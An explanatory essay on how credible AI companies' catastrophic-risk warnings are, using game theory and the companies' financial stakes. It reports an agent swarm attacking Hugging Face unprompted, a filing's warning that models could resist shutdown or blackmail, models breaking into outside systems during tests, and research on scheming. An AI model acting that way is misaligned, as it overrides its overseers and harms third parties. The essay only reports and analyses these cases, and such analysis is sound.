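# How credible are AI companies' warnings about catastrophic risk?

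## The warnings and the money at stake

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several of these companies say publicly that their technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems. These leaders also sell the technology, raise money on the prospect of better versions and, in many cases, own shares whose value depends on its progress. Some people therefore treat the warnings as advertising or lobbying, while others take them as reports from the people best placed to know.

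People disagree partly because they lump together four kinds of statements that commit the speaker to very different things: warnings, assessments of a company's own model, promises, and requests for regulation.

### Four kinds of statement

A warning is a statement that AI is or may become dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike many warnings, his has a date. But he framed it as a worry about what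 a swarm could do, so if no such attack had happened by September 2027, he would not have been proved wrong and would not owe anyone anything.

An assessment concerns the company's own model and draws on tests and records that outsiders mostly cannot see. Companies usually publish it in a system card, a report released alongside a new model, but they also make such statements to investors. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Anthropic said in the filing that AI models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a further warning that the company's models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures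 in place. The risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. The length proves little, because firms commonly list a sprawling set of risks before they go public, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News. The filing's wording is also general, whereas a system card can report how often a named model misbehaved in tests, which gives readers much more evidence for judging the warning.

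In the September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. These are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access who would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. Outsiders can later check whether the assessors arrived and what access they had.

The most detailed promises are safety frameworks, published policies that link levels of model capability to required safeguards. The company names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and then tests new models for it. If a model has that ability, the policy calls for stronger protections, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework,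 and each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

A company that calls for regulation is asking somebody else to act. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI, including compulsory risk assessments and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. How much such a proposal costs the company depends on whether a legislature adopts it and which firms the law would then restrain.

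A single document can mix all of these, and its wording can make them hard to tell apart. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a memo on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would follow a breach, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Without those details nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word, so although the statement sounds like a promise, it binds the company little more than a warning would.

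### The warnings since 2015

The warnings came before the revenue. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI that December. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the founders were motivated by fear of an AI slipping out of human control, and that they considered a nonprofit the most trustworthy structure for such work, in contrast to Google's commercial laboratory. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) recounts that he and other former OpenAI researchers set up Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely.

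Two statements in May 2023 brought the subject to wide public attention. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever called for democratic control over the limits and goals of superintelligent systems, which they expected to be more powerful than any technology yet created (quoted in part in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then OpenAI was selling subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Anthropic had hardly any sales, with revenue of $41 million for all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a profile of the company's finances.

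A blog post written before OpenAI existed can't have been meant to sell its products, which counts against the idea that the companies invented the danger once they had a product to promote. The post is weak evidence about why companies give warnings today, because a company with customers and shareholders still chooses which of its old beliefs to repeat, when, and in what words. It also doesn't show that the belief is accurate, even if it has been held for eleven years.

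By 2026 the warnings referred to events already under way. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its own work, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Amodei's essay appeared within days. One of his two reasons for fresh alarm was the Hugging Face attack.

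The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Building a new model takes a lot of programming and experimentation, and current models can do some of it. If each generation does more of this work, and does it better, the next will arrive sooner. Amodei wrote that this process was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, while CBS News described it as an ability that AI does not yet have. Both accounts can be true if Amodei meant models that speed up human researchers and CBS News meant models that build their successors without them. Anthropic told investors that a flaw in one model could pass into the models it helps to build, where people would find it hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

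Amodei had also changed his mind about the remedy. In September he argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but that the extra time would now be useful. By 30 November he was asking for legal limits on the pace of development and announcing a delay to Anthropic's next model, though he still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". A few hours later, Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a system perfectly aligned with human values if it became too much more intelligent than they are. They proposed limits that would rise as safety methods improve.

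### What the companies are worth

By then both companies had become enormous businesses. Such firms usually report a revenue run rate, which is recent sales projected over a full year. Anthropic's run rate comes from its IPO filing, as Reuters reported it in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its public figures come from its executives and from leaks. The newest are in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. An older valuation, in AP News' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025), comes from one person who was not authorised to speak.

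| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | The company, in its filing |
| Anthropic, actual revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | The company, in its filing |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | The company: its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in an interview |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed people, in Hindustan Times |
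| Anthropic, valuation at its IPO price, November 2026 | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with staff options and similar rights | The company's share price and share count |
| OpenAI, valuation in its latest financing | $1.25 trillion | Press reports that name no source |
| OpenAI, valuation in October 2025 | $500 billion | One unnamed person, in AP News |

The two run rates measure different things. OpenAI's leaves out sales through third-party platforms, as onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) points out, so the gap between the companies is probably smaller than the difference between $81 billion and $50 billion. Neither figure is profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and OpenAI loses far more.

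OpenAI and Anthropic have also made commitments for computing capacity that far exceed their sales. OpenAI's total around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Prothom Alo puts Anthropic's at nearly $900 billion, while *Anthropic's IPO* gives more than $600 billion over a decade with about eight partners. Many of Anthropic's agreements don't allow cancellation or require payment regardless of use. If a company with such agreements slows down, it loses sales and must keep paying for computing capacity it has less use for.

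Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, the largest IPO on record. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar, the CFO, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Growth has since stalled, and one unnamed person put November's run rate nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter.

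### Who profits

*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's seven founders each hold shares worth about $20 billion. Each sold about $280 million worth in the offering, under 2% of the holding, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the company's value. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding, and a founder who kept the pledge in full would still have about $4 billion. The founders also control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so other shareholders could not outvote them if they wanted to slow the company down for safety reasons.

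Staff have gained on a similar scale. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). Early recruits own far more than recent ones, but the filing does not give enough detail on individual holdings to show how widely they vary. Most of the wealth is still in shares they have not sold. Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and may sell a further 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Some were able to sell earlier, in April 2026, when Anthropic arranged a purchase of shares from current and former employees and other holders for about $4.66 billion, according to the filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The price was $25.91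 a share, less than a third of what the public paid seven months later.

OpenAI's staff could also sell shares before a listing. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 would account for roughly a third of the total. OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million at investors' request.

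The largest gains from Anthropic's listing went to two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google. Their stakes are worth about $316 billion together, more than twice the founders' combined holding. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Suppliers that own shares can profit from Anthropic's growth through both the computing they sell and the value of their shares. OpenAI's spending also matters to Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, because it is a major customer of both.

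Ten weeks after his 12 September warning, Amodei held about $20 billion in the company whose products he had described. Altman speaks for a company that needs investors' confidence for its own listing. Given these stakes, what should a listener infer from a warning?

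## When a statement by an interested party is evidence

A company with money at stake in a claim may still be telling the truth. The stake matters because it affects how often the company would make the claim if the claim were false. A listener who can roughly estimate that frequency can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a warning should change their beliefs.

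### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener puts the chance that frontier AI poses a serious danger at 0.2 before hearing from anyone. Suppose also that a company would warn of the danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. These numbers, and those in the examples below, are illustrative.

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely worlds, the danger is real in 20, and the company warns in 18 of those. It also warns in 48 of the 80 worlds where there is no serious danger. The listener therefore hears a warning in 66 worlds, of which 18 are dangerous, so the warning raises the chance of danger from 0.2 to 18/66, or about 0.27.

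Now suppose that a company in a safe world would warn with probability 0.1. There would then be 8 false warnings instead of 48, so 18 of the 26 worlds with a warning would be dangerous, and the chance of danger after a warning would rise to about 0.69. The company is as likely as before to warn of a real danger, so the change comes entirely from how often it would warn in a safe world.

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. The listener begins with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if there is danger divided by its probability if there is none. That ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. Two people who start with different odds can therefore hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree. With a ratio of 1.5, a sceptic who began with a probability of 0.02 moves to 0.03, while someone who began at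 0.5 moves to 0.6.

A company can give a false warning because it gains from alarm or because it has honestly misjudged the evidence. Either possibility weakens the warning in the same way. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signaling theory to AI developers and cautions that a signal can mislead without any intent to deceive, so people can question its meaning without accusing the sender of bad faith. Someone could think Amodei is honest and still give his warnings little weight, because they expect people who founded a company out of fear of AI to find cause for alarm in almost any evidence.

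Warnings from several companies may add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.2 before any warning, and each of five companies is 1.5 times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it isn't. If each company reached its view independently, five warnings would raise the chance to about 0.65. If all five warned for one shared reason, such as a law they all wanted, the chance would rise only to about 0.27, because the last four warnings would add almost nothing to the first. Frontier AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their warnings are probably only partly independent.

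A company's silence is also evidence. In the first example, the company says nothing in 2 of the dangerous worlds and 32 of the safe ones, so silence would lower the chance of danger to about 0.06. When a company warns more routinely, each warning is weaker evidence, and it would be more significant if the company stopped.

### Talk that costs nothing

The example treated the two warning probabilities as fixed. A real company considers how listeners will react when it chooses its words, and the listeners know that. Economists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which the speaker has no reason to change what it says and the listeners have no reason to change how they respond.

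*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the basic model of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by listeners. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), notes for an MIT course, works through the simplest version, which translates easily to AI. A company knows how severe the danger is on a scale from 0 to 1. The public knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the company, the public chooses how strongly to respond, on the same scale. The public's ideal response equals the severity, and the company's ideal equals the severity plus *b*, its bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual response and its ideal.

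A positive *b* means the company wants a stronger reaction than the facts justify. If the company wants a weaker one, the same results hold with the scale reversed.

If the company's bias *b* is positive at all, it cannot convey the exact severity. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the public takes reports at face value. A company that knows the severity is 0.40 will report 0.45, because that gets the response it wants. The public learns to subtract 0.05, the company adds more to compensate, and exact numbers stop being informative.

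Broad categories can remain credible, because moving up a whole category would produce a stronger response than the company wants. The public responds to each category with its midpoint. A company whose severity falls exactly on the boundary between two categories must find both midpoints equally good, or companies near the boundary would switch categories. This requires half the width of the lower category plus *b* to equal half the width of the upper category minus *b*, so each category is wider than the one below it by 4*b*.

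This limits how many categories there can be. If the lowest has width *w*, then *N* categories have widths *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, which add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total must be 1, the length of the scale, and *w* must be more than zero. So the number of distinguishable messages is the largest *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 when *N* is 3 and 1.2 when *N* is 4, so the company has three usable messages:

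| Message | Severity it covers | Public's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium danger | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High danger | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The company with a severity of 0.40 wants a response of 0.45. If it truthfully says "medium", it gets 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. Exaggerating to "high" would get it 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so it tells the truth. The three messages are coarse, but they cut the public's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.016, a reduction of about four-fifths.

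For *b* = 0.25, the left side equals 1 when *N* is 2. A second category would leave the first with no width, so one message covers the entire scale. A public that understood the company's bias would therefore learn nothing from its unsupported word, even if the company had excellent information and sincere staff.

The widths in the table also show that a vague warning doesn't prove bad faith. "High danger" covers more than half the scale because a speaker biased towards alarm can credibly describe small dangers more precisely than large ones. A company with this bias might know that the severity is 0.9 but have no credible way to tell others that it is 0.9 rather than 0.6.

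Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that talk can convey more as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in their proof that equilibria in their model exist, and the theorem still holds. Even when useful talk is possible, it may not happen. If the public ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and then the public is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap talk game has one.

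A speaker can be informative in ways that a one-dimensional scale leaves out. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by lying about which good is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an AI company that wanted to cause as much alarm as possible might be believable when it ranks cyberattacks above biological weapons. Wolitzky notes that this result may be fragile, because a small preference for one answer could decide what the speaker says. A company that sold cyber defences would have such a preference.

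A second informed speaker can also help the public learn the truth. Suppose two companies know the same facts, and the public has some response that both want to avoid. If the public responds that way whenever their reports conflict, each company does best by telling the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky warns that such a response may not exist in practice. Two companies with the same bias could also agree beforehand on the same exaggeration.

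### When restraint separates the sincere from the insincere

Speakers who cannot prove what they know can sometimes make their claims credible by doing something that would not be worthwhile if they were lying. The economist Michael Spence analysed such costly signals in 1973, using job applicants as his example. In Sobel's account (*Signaling Games*, 2007), an employer sees an applicant's education but not their ability. If able people find education easier, they can pursue it to a level that less able people would not find worthwhile, so the employer can infer ability from the degree.

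A company that holds back a profitable AI model may be doing something similar. Suppose credibility with the public and regulators is worth 2 to any company. A sincere company believes in the danger it describes, and avoiding that danger is worth another 5 to it. An insincere company doesn't believe in the danger, so it puts no value on avoiding it. Restraint is then worth 7 to the sincere company and 2 to the insincere one.

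| Cost of restraint | Sincere company | Insincere company | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 6 overall, so holds back | Gains 1 overall, so holds back | Nothing |
| 4 | Gains 3 overall, so holds back | Would lose 2, so carries on | Which company is sincere |
| 8 | Would lose 1, so carries on | Would lose 6, so carries on | Nothing |

Sincere and insincere companies behave differently only when restraint has a cost between 2 and 7. Below 2, an insincere company will also show restraint, because the good reputation it gains is worth more than the cost. Above 7, restraint isn't worthwhile even for a company that fully believes its own warning. Economists call the outcome a separating equilibrium when types of sender behave differently, as at a cost of 4, and a pooling equilibrium when they behave alike, as at 1 or 8.

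In each row, restraint costs both companies the same amount. Restraint at a cost of 4 is informative because the sincere company gains something that the insincere company doesn't value. Sobel gives the general requirement, called the single-crossing condition, that a stronger signal must be relatively more attractive to the kind of sender that wants to stand out. A sacrifice that both kinds would find equally painful, or equally painless, does not meet this condition. For example, if a company delayed a model that it lacked the computing power to sell, the delay would cost it little and reveal little about its beliefs.

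A company that carries on when restraint would cost 8 has not shown that it is insincere. Even carrying on when restraint would cost 4 may not show insincerity. Suppose a rival would build the same model anyway, so one company's restraint would remove only a fifth of the danger. Avoiding that fifth is worth 1 to the sincere company, so its total benefit from restraint falls from 7 to 3. It then carries on when restraint would cost 4, just as the insincere company does. Critics can fairly ask why a worried company keeps building, but its conduct fits both insincerity and a belief that stopping alone would achieve little.

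Whether a company holds back can also depend on how it expects the public to react. If restraint means giving up 6, a sincere company holds back when the public will give it credit, because it then gains 7. If the public treats all restraint as a publicity stunt, the company gains only 5 and carries on, so the public never sees any restraint that might change its mind. One solution from game theory, which Sobel describes, is the intuitive criterion. An insincere company could never gain by giving up 6 for credibility worth 2, so a public that saw a company make that sacrifice should conclude that it was sincere.

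The size of a company's sacrifice is a poor measure of how strongly it believes in a danger. In the separating equilibrium with the smallest sacrifices, each type of sender gives up just enough to stop the next type down from copying it. A sincere company would have no reason to sacrifice 6 if it could get the same safety from restraint by sacrificing slightly more than 2.

Even a company proven sincere can be mistaken. Suppose the listener who began with a 0.2 probability of danger knows that restraint has ruled out every insincere warning, and that sincere companies come to believe in danger with probability 0.9 when it is real and 0.3 when it is not. Of 100 worlds, 18 contain a correct warning and 24 a mistaken one, so the chance of danger after a warning is 18 in 42, or about 0.43. The company's sacrifice has added to the evidence, but the remaining doubt is about its judgment. To remove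 that doubt, outsiders need to see the evidence behind the warning, not further sacrifice.

Rosenstock applies similar reasoning to promises of good conduct. A signal of ethical intent must reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and declarations of ethical commitment alone do not, because a company can publish principles without changing anything it does. Rosenstock judges a signal by how hard it would be to send without performing the action. But signals that pass this test may be too expensive for a company to send and stay competitive, so market pressure can push companies towards the signals that tell the public least. Each pause or withheld model that an AI company announces needs the same scrutiny of what the company gave up and who else would have given up as much.

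### Facts that outsiders can check

A company has less room to mislead people about facts they can check. In models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both from 1981, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts these models with cheap talk and describes their striking result that the speaker ends up revealing everything, even when they would much rather hide it. Economists call this process unravelling.

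Suppose every AI company has run the same safety test. Scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each company can either publish its true score or say nothing. If every company stayed silent, the public would assume an average score of 50. Companies that scored above 50 would then publish, because silence would make them look worse than they are. The public would now know that the remaining silent companies average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only a company that scored 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. The public can therefore learn about bad results without trusting the companies' intentions, by assuming the worst of any company that stays silent.

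This argument depends on conditions that often fail. One is that publishing does the company no harm. If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points would, because the results help competitors or attackers, then companies below 20 stay silent. A company at exactly 20 has no reason to prefer either choice, because publishing would leave it with a net 10, which is also the average of the silent group.

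Another condition is that the public knows the company has a score to publish. If there is an even chance that any given company never ran the test, companies with scores below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have no score. A company might even avoid running a test for that reason. This matters a good deal for AI, where each company largely decides which tests to run on an unreleased model. Requiring every company to run a certain test could therefore reveal a lot, even if companies did not have to publish the results, provided that the public knew the test had taken place.

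Unravelling also requires the public to know which way the company wants to distort the truth. A company clearly wants its safety scores to look good, but it could have reason to either hide or exaggerate evidence that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, since that evidence might frighten a regulator and impress an investor. Silence about such evidence therefore has no clear worst interpretation, so the public can't pressure the company to disclose it by assuming the worst.

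Companies could lie in most of their statements, but lying would have drawbacks. Kartik models this situation by assuming that a bigger lie is worse for the speaker, who may risk an audit and a penalty, have to falsify records, or simply dislike lying. Kartik finds that nearly all speakers who want to appear higher on some scale inflate their claims, and that listeners expect this and discount them. Listeners would therefore discount an honest speaker's accurate statement too. One of Kartik's examples is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations of a company's shares when their firms also do underwriting business with that company.

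When speakers exaggerate, those with the most extreme things to report all use the strongest words available, so listeners cannot tell them apart. This happens however large the penalty for lying, though a larger penalty reduces the number of speakers who do it. If AI companies wanted to sound alarming, their warnings would converge on the strongest words in the same way. After the heads of three companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, they had no stronger word left for a danger that looked worse in 2026. Readers can learn more from details that a later investigation could contradict, such as the test results in a system card.

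### Warnings between rivals

AI companies also warn each other. A rival laboratory has staff who can judge technical evidence, but it has reason to be suspicious, because a laboratory gets ahead by frightening its competitor into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem by modelling two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system that can produce evidence of an approaching danger. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

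One of the paper's two results is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each laboratory fears losing its position in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high to be useful. As a result, even compelling warnings don't lead the laboratories to work together on safety.

The other result is that a laboratory can destroy trust in the evidence it shares with a rival if it discloses selectively to make a danger look more severe. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the rival also starts with a 0.2 probability of danger and will fund the safety project only if that probability reaches 0.5. If the first laboratory would warn of a real danger with probability 0.9, its warnings can persuade the rival only if it would warn when there is no danger with probability 0.225 or less. A laboratory known for showing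 only its most frightening results will exceed that limit, and the rival will then ignore its true warnings as well as its false ones.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This fits the economics of checkable facts, since exaggeration is risky when the listener will soon know the truth. It also suggests a trade-off, because a rival that can nearly reproduce the evidence probably has a nearly as capable model, and so has the best chance of taking the lead if the company giving the warning slows down.

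The paper also uses the model to examine whether laboratories could game current early warning systems. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure draws on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers' intentions.

The model's results are deduced from its assumptions, so they cannot show that any real laboratory has inflated its evidence or ignored a sound warning. The model also includes only two laboratories, while the real race has at least five serious competitors. A third company could confirm a warning, or could profit by ignoring it while the other two slowed down. Real warnings also reach governments and the public, who don't lose a place in the race by believing them. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why companies distrust one another than for deciding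 how much everyone else should trust them.

Believing that AI is dangerous may not be enough to change how a company acts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces the competitors that the danger is greater than they thought. The pressure to deploy first hardly changes, because the disaster doesn't alter what each competitor stands to win or lose. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as legal liability for harm. If the model is right, a company that keeps racing after a disaster might still have understood the danger.

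### Admissions against interest

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it hurts the person who makes it, and Bayes' rule supports this up to a point. A company that loses by calling its product dangerous has little reason to do so when the product is safe. This lowers the probability of a false alarm, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.1, in which case a warning raises the probability of danger to 0.69 instead of 0.27.

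The cheap talk model gives a more exact version of the rule. Wolitzky describes a condition under which a speaker with an upward bias can credibly "confess" to having the lowest value on the scale. Suppose a company has a bias of 0.05 towards alarm, and the public ignores all talk and always responds at 0.5. A company that knows there is no danger wants a response of 0.05. If it says so and the public believes it, the response is 0, which is much closer to 0.05 than 0.5 is. Only companies that know the severity is below 0.2 would gain by saying the same, so the public can conclude that the danger is low.

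A company's warning counts as an admission against interest only if the company would rather play the danger down. If it gains from alarm, the believable admission is a statement that the danger is small. A warning can be worded identically in both cases, so readers cannot identify an admission against interest from the text alone.

A company with a strong enough bias won't admit that there is no danger. With a bias of 0.3, a company that knows there is no danger wants a response of 0.3. The response is 0.5 if it says nothing and 0 if it admits the truth, so it says nothing, because 0.5 is closer to what it wants. The public therefore shouldn't infer anything from such a company's failure to offer reassurance.

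A statement can be weak evidence even if it could damage the speaker, as with the routine risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing. If a company would include such warnings with probability 0.95 whether or not the danger was serious, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who had put the chance of serious danger at 0.2 has no reason to change that estimate. A specific admission that most companies would have left out deserves more weight than a general one that their lawyers would have required.

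A company that admits a small fault may win trust that it can use later, when it denies a large one. If that trust is worth more than the harm the admission does, an insincere company will make the admission too, just as it will accept restraint that does it little harm. An admission is therefore good evidence only if it harms the speaker more than an insincere speaker would gain from it, counting every audience that hears it. A warning about AI may drive away some cautious customers, but it may also attract recruits, impress investors with the power of the product or encourage laws that burden smaller rivals. Whether the warning is an admission or an advertisement depends on whether the harm to the company outweighs these benefits.

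## Whether warnings of catastrophe pay the companies that give them

Critics have suggested that a warning of catastrophe might benefit a company in four ways. It might make the product seem powerful to investors and customers, lead to rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, or give the company a defence when something goes wrong. These explanations rest on different assumptions, and evidence for one can count against another, though people often group them together as hype or fear-mongering.

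### Danger as advertising

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to handle it. Anthropic was then trying to raise billions of dollars at a $350 billion valuation, and Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns* connected the warning to the fundraising. On this view, an investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity concludes that it could also do a great deal of profitable work. The investor worries less about the danger, perhaps expecting somebody else to prevent it, and pays more for the shares. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* gives the cynics' version of the pitch: "Our product could destroy the world; imagine what it can do for your KPIs" (a firm's performance targets).

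In June 2026 Daily Sabah quoted Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, as saying that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". On this theory, the companies are advertising their caution, rather than their power, to people who already distrust AI.

Anthropic's prospectus is a fair test of both versions, because it was addressed to the investors whom the warnings supposedly attract. Readers disagree about what it shows. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its list of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own people share the concern about existential risk. But the newsletter writer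 thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal business. Both readings can be right, because the list of risks runs to 93 pages and could still say very little about extinction.

In its prospectus, Anthropic passed up some chances to sell shares by frightening people. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, but said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. In their letter, which had the most room for persuasion, the founders described the company as founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, Mint reported. This is closer to Marcus's theory than to Tangermann's. But a prospectus is an imperfect test, because lawyers shape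 it and investors can sue over it.

An opinion column in Hindustan Times offers another version of this argument, that progress has stalled and talk of slowing down hides this without hurting valuations. There is some evidence that progress has not stalled at Anthropic, at least. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

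### Rules that only large firms can afford

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of frightening the government into regulation that would sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher who worked at Meta for many years, has made a similar argument. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's leading firms shape its rules to their own advantage.

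The argument holds only if warnings make a law more likely, the law hurts rivals more than it hurts the company, and the company gains more from weaker competition than it loses by complying. The second condition is easy to believe. Suppose a law cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, at its October annual run rate of $81 billion, takes in that much in under six hours, while a laboratory with annual sales of $100 million would lose half its revenue. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should write the safety standards for the entire world.

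Whether the last step holds depends on the rules. In November, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Denar in *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, Amodei proposed that Congress forbid companies to use their newest models to train the next ones for 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would most slow the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. Other parts of his programme fit the charge much better. He wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Both would hold back Chinese competitors. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that Anthropic has cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the closed models it sells.

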